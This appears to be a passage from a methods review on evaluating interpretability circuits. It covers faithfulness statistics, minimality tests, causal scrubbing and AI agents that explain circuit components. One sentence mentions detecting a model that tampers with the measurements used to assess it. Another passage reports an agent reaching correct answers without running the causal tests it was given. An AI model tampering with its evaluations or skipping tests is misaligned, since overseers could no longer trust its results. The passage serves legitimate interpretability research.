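An invented example shows how the target and sampling error interact. Suppose that a search produces circuits with these true faithfulness scores:

| Edges kept | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

A faithfulness target of 80% selects the circuit with 5% of the edges, 90% selects the one with 10%, and 95% selects the one with 20%. Raising the target from 80% to 95% therefore makes the circuit four times as large. Extra edges also contribute less as the circuit grows. Going from 1% to 2% of the edges adds 27 points of faithfulness, while going from 10% to 20% adds ten times as many edges but only 6 points.

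In practice, the researcher only has estimates of these scores. If each has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors are independent, the rule selects each size with the following probabilities:

| Target | 5% of edges | 10% of edges | 20% of edges | More than 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 77% | 23% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 85% | 31% | 62% | 7% | under 1% |
| 90% | 4% | 48% | 45% | 3% |
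| 95% | under 1% | 11% | 53% | 36% |

With a target of 90%, two researchers using the same method on different samples of prompts would report different sizes 57% of the time. Scoring every size on the same prompts wouldn't help much, because even if all the sizes shared the same error, the rule would choose a circuit with 10% of the edges in 46% of samples and one with 20% in 43%.

A more cautious rule would require the lower confidence bound to reach the target. The one-sided 95% bound is 0.066 below the measured score. If the measured scores equaled the true scores, the 5% circuit would have a bound of 0.76 and miss a target of 0.80, while the 10% circuit would pass with 0.83. The researcher would have to accept a circuit twice as large or use about five times as many prompts. Under either rule, researchers who tune the size on some prompts need different prompts for the final score.

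### Scores that combine many sizes

The MIB benchmark compares methods without choosing a size. Mueller and colleagues ask each method for circuits of many sizes and summarise the whole faithfulness curve with two numbers:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here *k* is the proportion of edges allowed, Cₖ is the circuit the method finds at that size, and *f* is faithfulness. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve (higher is better). CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1 (0 is best). The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges) and joins the points with straight lines to estimate the areas.

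CPR and CMD treat circuits that do better than the model differently. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.6 for the standard method on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. On average across sizes, those circuits favoured the correct name 5.6 times as strongly as the model did, relative to the empty circuit. This is a very good CPR, but such circuits describe the model's behaviour poorly. CMD penalises a score of 1.5 as much as one of 0.5, so it better measures whether a method finds circuits that behave like the model.

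As a rough guide to scale, a method whose circuits scored 0 at every size up to 50% would have a CMD of 0.75. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and EAP-IG had 0.03. Methods that select whole nodes had CMDs of 0.24 and 0.36, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes their circuits large.

Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) objects that the scores weight the range from 1% to 2% of the components the same as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking already works. With MIB's ten sizes, the measurement at 50% of the edges has 40% of the total weight, while the one at 1% has less than 1%.

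The invented curve has a CPR of 0.949 and a CMD of 0.051, if the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model 1. Suppose one new method raises the score from 0.35 to 0.70 at 1% of edges and from 0.62 to 0.80 at 2%. Another raises only the score at 20%, from 0.96 to 1.00. The first improvement would be far more useful to someone who wants a small circuit, but it adds only 0.007 to the CPR, while the second adds 0.018. *Slaying the Hydra* also reports average performance on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% of edges counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. On that scale, between 1% and 100% of edges, the first improvement raises the average nearly six times as much as the second.

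A benchmark score of this kind shows which method is better on average, but not which circuit to report. Faithfulness can be misleading even between circuits of equal size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on a held-out test of behaviour. The paper suggests that a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement values on the ablated edges, even though the model never receives those values in normal use.

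### Five tests of a finished circuit

Shi and colleagues offer a way to check whether a circuit contains too much or too little. They test for three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs like the model, the rest of the model can't do the task, and it has no unnecessary edges.

The *equivalence* test, described earlier, checks whether the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often, here with a tolerance of 0.1. The null hypothesis is that they do, and this is assumed unless the data contradict it.

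To test *independence*, the researchers ablate the circuit and score what remains of the model. If the circuit alone was responsible for the model's performance on the task, these scores should be unrelated to the full model's. They measure the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffle one set many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

*Minimality* requires a standard for how small an edge's effect must be before the edge counts as unnecessary. The researchers obtain one by adding edges that probably don't matter:

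1. They remove one edge from the circuit and measure the average change in its score.
2. They make an "inflated" circuit by adding a random path from input to output that includes at least one new edge.
3. They remove one of the new edges and measure the change again.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 between 1,000 and 10,000 times to see how much removing an irrelevant edge usually matters.
5. They call the original edge unnecessary if its effect is clearly not larger than 90% of these random effects, after correcting for the number of edges they test.

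The circuit fails if it contains even one unnecessary edge.

The other two tests are easier and compare the circuit with 100 random circuits of a set size. For *sufficiency*, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of them. For *partial necessity*, ablating the circuit must do more damage than ablating at least 90% of the random ones. The researchers can make either test harder by using larger random circuits.

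In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data fail to show a fault. But it passes the last two only if the data show that it beats random circuits.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two synthetic circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The synthetic circuits come from Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. Of the other four, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley"), and the docstring circuit predicts the next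 argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Circuit outscores model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr, reversal | always equal | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion | always equal | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% of inputs | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
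| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The text makes clear that a tick in the paper's results table means a pass, although the table's caption says it means a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse these results. It is less clear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text says it is, but an appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits are, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges have a significant effect.

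The researchers also removed edges from least to most important. They could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges without reducing its faithfulness, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little effect, so the published circuits were larger than necessary by this measure. Faithfulness for IOI didn't fall steadily as they removed more edges, which they attribute to the circuit's complexity, including heads that make the correct name less likely.

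All four discovered circuits did well against random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful even than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit of that size will almost certainly lack something important, so outperforming it is not very impressive. If a task needs 100 edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it includes all 100 about once in 38,000 attempts. A circuit that contains the necessary edges can therefore pass the test even if it also contains many useless ones.

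Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating random edges from outside it, but the docstring circuit failed this test when the researchers drew the random edges from the whole model. Ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model when they used patched values, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

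A more general weakness is that a circuit can pass the equivalence and independence tests because there is too little data. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study how often a flawed circuit would pass. By their formula for the equivalence test, a circuit that outscored the model on only 5 of 20 prompts would have a p-value of about 0.13, so it would pass at the usual 5% level. A circuit that outscored the model on 50 of 200 prompts, the same proportion, would clearly fail. A passing result on either test therefore means little without the number of prompts.

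*Slaying the Hydra* adds a way to penalise circuits for being too broad. It measures how much removing the circuit damages the target task, scaled so that 1 is the damage from patching every candidate component, and subtracts the average damage to other tasks. A circuit that contains much of the model would score badly because removing it would also harm the other tasks.

### Why testing one edge at a time isn't enough

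An edge can look essential only because of another edge that is equally unnecessary. In the post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván give a simple example with nodes. One node, A, does a task perfectly, while two others always add −1 and +1 to the output. Removing either of those two ruins the output, so all three look essential when nodes are tested one at a time, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged.

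The example also shows that minimality depends on the choice of units. If the researcher treats the −1 and +1 nodes as one unit, that unit is unnecessary by the same test. Dividing the model into smaller units can therefore make a circuit with unnecessary parts look minimal.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six results with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

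| Grade | What it guarantees | Example that meets this grade but not the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁⊕x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works anywhere in the network | x₂ |

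Greedy pruning goes through the components and removes each one if the circuit still works without it. A single pass guarantees only the weakest grade, while repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees the second. Greedy pruning reaches the third grade if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, but the uneven IOI results suggest that real circuits don't always meet this condition.

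### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of finding a set of at most *u* neurons in a multilayer perceptron that gives the network's output by itself. They proved that no fast method for solving this problem in general is likely to exist.

For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it, but no algorithm can find such a circuit in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may be difficult.

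Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest is also hard. The same paper proves that, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of its size. The problem remains intractable even for shallow networks.

Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find. Suppose the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small are in some fixed order. The circuit with all of them is faithful and the circuit with none isn't, so at some point adding the next edge on the list makes an unfaithful circuit faithful. The researcher can find such a point in about 15 tests by testing the first half of the list, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Removing the last edge added would make the resulting circuit unfaithful, but any number of the others may be useless.

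Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed results of methods such as ACDC. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time is unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably, but it can find quasi-minimal ones, which may work well while containing many unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues found failures that fit this account, though the IOI circuit came from a manual search.

These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues computed lower bounds on circuit size in small image classifiers. Greedy pruning sometimes found a circuit exactly as small as the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit met their criteria. But their method relies on software that verifies a network's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs, which doesn't yet scale to large language models. For those models, researchers can usually say only that a search found nothing smaller.

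### Retraining the model to shrink its circuit

*Circuit Condensation* approaches the problem from the other side, by changing the model until a smaller circuit is enough. Senthil Kumar adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Remove the weakest 30%.
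3. Train the adapter so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the change only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The study covered four behaviours in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at comparable accuracy. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller in the most extreme run. The reduction was about 18-fold for IOI and induction but only 2.7-fold for docstrings. On a test set not used in the search, 91 of 96 circuits stayed within the accuracy limit.

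These sizes aren't comparable with the edge counts in most other studies. Senthil Kumar uses one shared input for all the attention heads in a layer instead of the usual three inputs per head, so GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges rather than 32,491.

A control experiment shows that the retraining helps make the circuits smaller. The same search without any weight changes produced larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Retraining for one task shrank the circuit for that task but left the circuits for the other three at their usual size.

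Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset. Eleven of the nineteen were exactly minimal. In the worst of the other eight, the search had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough, so greedy pruning can keep far more edges than necessary even in tiny circuits. In every circuit examined, tests of pairs also found edges whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. The matching circuits in the unmodified models had at least 68 edges, so testing every subset would have been infeasible. Testing every pair would have taken a median of 55 times as many ablations, though this was still practical in some cases.

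But it is less clear which model such a circuit explains. Senthil Kumar says that it describes the adapted model and tracks the original closely, though not necessarily exactly. In the median run, the circuit and the original model gave the same answer on 96.5% of test prompts. The circuit also predicted the original model's errors better than an unmodified circuit of the same size did in 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the adapter was trained to reproduce the original model's outputs.

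Evidence about the internal mechanism is more mixed. The condensed IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 24 heads, and 17 of them are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues described. In all 32 combinations, the condensed circuit's edges overlapped far more than expected by chance with those that EAP-IG ranked highly in the original model. So the retraining seems to have concentrated the behaviour in connections that already mattered. However, the condensed circuit lacks three of the eight Backup Name Mover Heads, which help the original model compensate for damage.

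One experiment suggests that Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm describes the condensed, retrained circuit better than it describes GPT-2 small. Senthil Kumar changed the signal that, according to their explanation, the S-Inhibition Heads carry. If the explanation is right, the model should switch to the other name. The condensed circuit switched in 93% of cases, but the unmodified model switched in only 64.5%. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would therefore be too confident that the algorithm describes GPT-2 small.

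A condensed circuit is good evidence that a model with slightly different weights can do the task using only those edges, but it doesn't show that the original model does. The search without retraining rarely found circuits that small, which suggests the same edges would often not be enough with the original weights. A researcher who wants to explain the original model could check this directly by running the same edges without the adapter and reporting that faithfulness score too.

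## Choosing how detailed the candidate function should be

After choosing a circuit, researchers can describe what it computes in a few words, with an exact formula, or with a table of every input and its output. A vague description is hard to refute, but adding too much detail may produce one that only restates the data.

Some researchers find the circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm that could do the task and look for parts of the network that implement it. In both cases, different algorithms can match each other's answers on every prompt, so researchers can't tell from the network's ordinary outputs which one it uses. Two methods test a proposed description more directly by swapping activations between prompts.

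### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction treats the candidate function as a small causal model with variables that a researcher can set by hand. The researcher changes a variable in this model, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether both give the same output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z:

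1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model. Here, the model first computes S = x + y and then adds z.
2. Propose a location in the network that might hold S.
3. Run the network on one input, such as (1, 2, 3), but patch in that location's activations from another, such as (4, 5, 6). This form of activation patching is called an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same change in the causal model. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

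If the location held only x instead, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum, the output would be 15, and if it played no role, the output would stay at 6. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network and the causal model give the same output for every pair, and a similar test shows where the network holds z, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network.

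The match is usually partial. Geiger and colleagues studied two networks that classify the logical relation between sentences containing words such as "every" and "no". The one based on BERT, a pretrained language model, was 88% accurate, and parts of it matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm. The other was 46% accurate and showed no such structure.

The second step often involves a search over many locations, which leaves room for selection bias.

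### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead makes every swap that should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw the candidate function as a graph and match each of its nodes to a node in the network.
2. Pick a random reference input from the dataset and start at the output.
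3. Consider each component that feeds the current node. If it matters under the hypothesis, pick another random input that has the same value of the feature it supposedly computes. Work out the component's activation from that input by repeating steps 3 and 4 one level further back.
4. If components don't matter under the hypothesis, use their activations from an unrelated random input.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with the model's normal performance.

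Suppose the hypothesis is that a component detects whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The researcher may then replace the component's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both lists start with a number greater than 3.

Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. The first claim scored 88% when combined with the second and 84% when combined with the third, but all three together scored only 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps and so have more ways to fail. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one node allows no meaningful swaps and always scores 100%. Scores are therefore hard to compare between hypotheses with different levels of detail.

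The method can also guide revisions. A simple account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed information through additional paths, and treated three earlier heads as a special case. The revised account recovered 86%, but the researchers chose the changes post hoc to raise that score.

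Causal scrubbing tests only whether the hypothesis groups inputs correctly, and it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If every prompt contained a year in the 1700s, for example, it couldn't show whether a head uses "1742" or only "42". An incomplete hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

### Three descriptions of the greater-than task

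The greater-than task, in which a model supplies the last two digits of an end year, makes it easy to compare levels of detail. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts whose start years ended in 02 through 98. They measured the probability of years later than the start year minus the probability of other years. This difference averaged 81.7% for the full model and 72.7% for their circuit. Attention heads in the circuit pass the start year to the last token position, where late MLP blocks raise the probability of later years.

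A researcher could describe this behaviour at three levels of detail. The rule in the middle row below is invented, loosely based on the finding that the model's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year.

| Description | Numbers needed | Prediction for start year 41 | Prediction for start year 01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model favours later years | 0 | More than half the probability is on 42–99 | More than half is on 02–99 |
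| The next 20 years share 90% equally, and all other years share 10% | 2 | 4.5% for each year from 42 to 61, 0.125% for each other year | 4.5% for each year from 02 to 21, 0.125% for each other year |
| Lookup table from each start year to its average output distribution | 9,603 | The average measured for 41 | None |

The first description rules out little. A model that ignored the start year and always answered "99" would satisfy it perfectly, so Hanna, Liu and Variengien also measured how sharply the probabilities rise just after the start year.

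If only the most probable answer matters, there are 100^97, or 10^194, ways to assign one of 100 answers to each of the 97 start years. About 10^152 of these make every answer later than its start year. The description "the answer is later than the start year" therefore supplies about 140 of the 644 bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to single out one assignment.

A vague description also weakens the swapping tests. Suppose a researcher runs a prompt with start year 60 but patches in the heads' outputs from a prompt with start year 30. If the heads carry the year, the model should now favour years after 30. If the patch did nothing, the model would still favour years after 60, which are also after 30. The first description would pass in both cases, while the rule would pass only if most of the probability moved to 31–50.

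The lookup table has the opposite problem. It has 97 rows with 99 free numbers each (the hundredth follows because the probabilities sum to 1), and it reproduces every measured average exactly, including any sampling noise. But it gives no prediction for start years absent from the data, such as 01, which the researchers used in their counterfactual prompts. The table therefore can't predict what should happen when they patch in activations from those prompts.

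The model itself may also use something like a lookup table. Hanna, Liu and Variengien note that the MLPs could have memorised which years are greater than each start year. They found that the model's internal representations of the years are arranged in order, which suggests some knowledge of numbers, but removing the directions that showed this order hardly changed performance. The circuit also activates when it shouldn't. If the start year is BC, the end year should be a smaller number, but the model still predicts a larger one. They conclude that the mechanism is probably somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

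More prompts of the same kind might not show whether the model uses a table or a rule. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so the model could have memorised an answer for each. A complete table and a rule could then agree on every start year, and both would group prompts by the same two digits, so causal scrubbing would give them the same score. A researcher would have to look at how the MLPs produce their output, for instance by giving them an artificial activation halfway between two years.

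### Putting a price on detail

Description length offers a way to weigh detail against fit. The researcher adds the number of bits needed to write down the description to the number needed to record the data with its help:

total length = L(description) + L(data given the description)

An answer with probability *p* under the description takes −log₂ *p* bits to record, so a better description reduces the number of bits needed to record the data. A more detailed description also takes more bits to state, so the preferred description is the one that minimizes the total bits for the description and the data together.

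The figures below are invented, except the length of the table itself, which is 10 bits for each of its 9,603 numbers. The data are answers sampled from the model, and the researcher has assigned probabilities to "favours later years" so that it can be scored. The last three columns give the total length in bits for different numbers of answers.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits per answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 2 million answers |
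| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours later years | 50 | 6.0 | **650** | 60,050 | 12,000,050 |
| Rule | 200 | 5.0 | 700 | **50,200** | 10,000,200 |
| Lookup table | 96,030 | 4.9 | 96,520 | 145,030 | **9,896,030** |

The vague description has the shortest total length up to 150 answers, the rule from there to about 958,000, and the table beyond that. The penalty therefore discourages detail only until there is enough data to offset the added length. The table can have the shortest total length even though it gives no prediction for a new start year, so a short total length doesn't guarantee that a description extends beyond the data.

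The result also depends on the language the researcher uses for the description. Exclusive-or is a single symbol in a language that includes ⊕, but in a language with only "and", "or" and "not" it takes four operations, as in "(x or y) and not (x and y)". If a new term shortened the rule above from 200 bits to 100, the rule would beat the vague description even with 100 answers (600 bits against 650).

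Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount hardly matters for descriptions millions of bits long, but it can change which of two short descriptions of similar length is shorter. A researcher should therefore fix the language before comparing explanations. Otherwise, it is easy to add a term to the language that makes a preferred explanation look simple.

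### When many explanations pass

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for small multilayer perceptrons that compute Boolean functions. In a network trained on exclusive-or, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from the algorithm didn't give a unique answer either, as there were 159 perfect ways to map a candidate algorithm onto the network.

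Non-identifiability therefore affects interpretations as well as circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more valid explanations, and that more than one remained even when they preferred simple or sparse ones.

The function has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has few chances to give a wrong answer. A language task has far more inputs and would rule out more candidates, but a language model also contains many more candidates, too many to list. The study gives strong evidence that passing the usual tests doesn't make an explanation unique, but it doesn't show how many explanations would pass in a large model.

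Other researchers tried to break such ties in an even smaller exclusive-or network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. The two best remained effectively tied when the researchers added noise to the inputs or used values far outside the normal range. Changing the activations of neurons inside the circuits favoured one of the two only slightly. When the researchers set the neurons outside the circuits to extreme values, the full model's output changed in ways neither subcircuit could account for.

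They also trained a version of the network without noise. In that version, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on inputs outside the normal range. More tests can therefore separate the candidates but rank them differently, so a researcher who chose the test after seeing the results could choose which candidate came out best.

### Describing single neurons

The same choice of detail arises when researchers describe one neuron at a time. For image models, a common method finds the concepts that best match the parts of the images where a neuron is active. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) combines up to three concepts into a formula such as "(cat or dog) and brown". The score is the area where the formula and the neuron's activity overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A segmentation model marks the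 concepts in each image, so users can supply any list of concepts.

The list affects the result. For the strongest activations, explanations based on human labels and on the segmentation model's labels agreed on only 56% of the concepts. One neuron was explained as "CD player" using the human labels and "video player" using the model's, though both probably refer to the same kind of object. Differences in granularity affected 12% of all concepts.

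La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations of a model that identifies bird species. A method with a fixed list of concepts often gave labels such as "bird" or "animal". It got the best rating for matching the images (3.83 out of 5, against 3.32 for the new method) but scored much lower than the new method for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30). A label like "bird" is nearly always correct for this model, but it doesn't explain how the model tells one species from another.

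Users of the new method can inspect an explanation and add concepts that seem to be missing. One neuron's original explanation consisted of labels such as "trade name" and "brand name", and the explanation's score rose after the researchers added shop-related concepts. They argue that this is safe because the search ignores any new concept that matches the neuron less well. Ignoring poor suggestions does not prevent selection bias, however. The new score would be more convincing if it were measured on images that nobody had looked at while choosing the concepts.

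Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test their proposed concepts on new images. They propose concepts based on the images that activate a neuron most, then generate images of each concept. They count how often these images activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images do. For one neuron, the rate was 98% for "curly dense coat" but only 26% for a concept involving small round beards, although both concepts came from images that strongly activated it.

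For a standard image classifier, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But the 86% excludes every concept that scored below the initial average, which automatically raises the result. Without the verification step, the average was 73%, still clearly better than the earlier method. The test also can't show that a description is too narrow. A neuron that responds to all curly textures would also respond to curly coats, so "curly dense coat" would score well even though it describes only part of what the neuron responds to.

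Sometimes neurons compute a function only as a group. Hanna, Liu and Variengien examined the 3,072 neurons in one of the MLP blocks that matter for the greater-than task. The ten most important neurons together compute a rough version of the comparison, but no single neuron computes it. Someone could therefore describe each neuron correctly and still miss what the group does.

### Agents that propose component functions

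AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent runs experiments on each component of a circuit and describes the component's role. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its descriptions with those published by human researchers for six circuits. The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and interpreted them in one step.

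The comparison itself had several weaknesses:

- **The published answer may be wrong or incomplete.** Earlier work had called one head a "previous-token head", but the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A single label fits badly when a head behaves differently on different inputs.
- **Comparing only the final descriptions hides the method.** An agent that tests its ideas carefully gets the same score as one that guesses correctly.
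- **The model may already know the answer.** Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles. When the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, its performance dropped, so memory can't explain everything.

Coarse answers are also easier to guess. The published greater-than explanation has only two groups of components. If these are the heads that pass on the year and the MLPs that compare it, an agent could sort all 12 components correctly just by checking whether each is a head or an MLP.

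Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored groupings from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and human researchers' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The human groupings are better than chance but fit the model only loosely. The test checks only which heads belong together, so it can't detect a wrong description of a correct group.

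Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memorised answers by using 84 small circuits whose functions are known from the programs used to build them. They scored each component's explanation at two levels of detail: a tag from a list of five general roles, and a written note on what the component does in that task.

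| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Quality of notes (0–1) | Code that ran without errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% |

The agents look much better on tags than on notes, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Tags are also easier to guess. The most common tag applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time.

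The agents' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, and most failures came when they had to test those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 31 of the tasks without a prescribed procedure. It ran a causal intervention in only 15, relied on observation alone in 12, and never loaded the model in the other 4. It still identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did, so a correct answer was poor evidence that the agent had tested anything.

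Results on these small circuits also didn't carry over well to a natural one, a 10-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the components correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best notes on the small circuits, got only one right. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's activity was correlated with the answer. All these results come from models current in the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

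### One true algorithm or the level that suits the use

Researchers disagree about whether to look for a single correct description. On one view, the network carries out a definite computation and an explanation is right only if it describes that computation, so if 85 circuits pass the tests, the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues think that non-identifiability is a problem if an explanation is meant to provide understanding. They suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

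The other view is that an explanation is a tool, so its level of detail should depend on its use. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control a model. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *Causal Scrubbing*, goes further in a later review of that work. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. He thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to assess it.

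Part of this disagreement is over nested explanations, which can both be true. For nearly every start year, the rule with exact probabilities implies the vaguer statement that "the model favours later years". The choice between them depends on the purpose. The vaguer one may be enough for someone deciding which components to edit, but someone who wants to forecast the model's answers needs the rule.

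Many of the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted are probably not related in this way. If a neuron computes "and" under one interpretation and "or" under another, with its activations read in the same way, the two interpretations can't both be right. A practical purpose can justify ignoring that conflict only if both lead to the same predictions in the situations that matter. For a model in use, those situations may include untested inputs, such as the BC dates that made GPT-2 small predict years in the wrong direction.

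The practical view also requires researchers to state their purpose, and how accurate the description must be to serve it, before they see the results. Otherwise, if a prediction failed, they could switch to a vaguer description and say that it was all they needed.

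## Splitting the data into strata to find mechanisms that averages hide

Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.98 on 90% of inputs and 0.20 on the rest. Its average is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.90, above the usual 80% target. A circuit that scores 0.90 on every kind of input has the same average, but the first circuit lacks something the model needs for one input in ten. Scoring each stratum separately would reveal the difference.

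### Estimating faithfulness by stratum

Suppose that every prompt has its own faithfulness score and that stratum *h* makes up a known share W_h of the inputs the claim covers. The researcher draws n_h prompts from each stratum and averages their scores to get f_h. The stratified mean and its variance are

f = Σ W_h f_h

Var(f) = Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the scores within the stratum. The 95% confidence interval for a single stratum is about f_h ± 1.96 σ_h / √n_h. If two strata vary equally, one with a ninth as many prompts has an interval three times as wide.

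The table compares two ways to spend 200 prompts on the invented example, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 in both strata.

| Prompts drawn | Common stratum (90%) | Rare stratum (10%) | Overall mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 common, 20 rare | ±0.07 | ±0.22 | ±0.07 |
| 100 common, 100 rare | ±0.10 | ±0.10 | ±0.09 |

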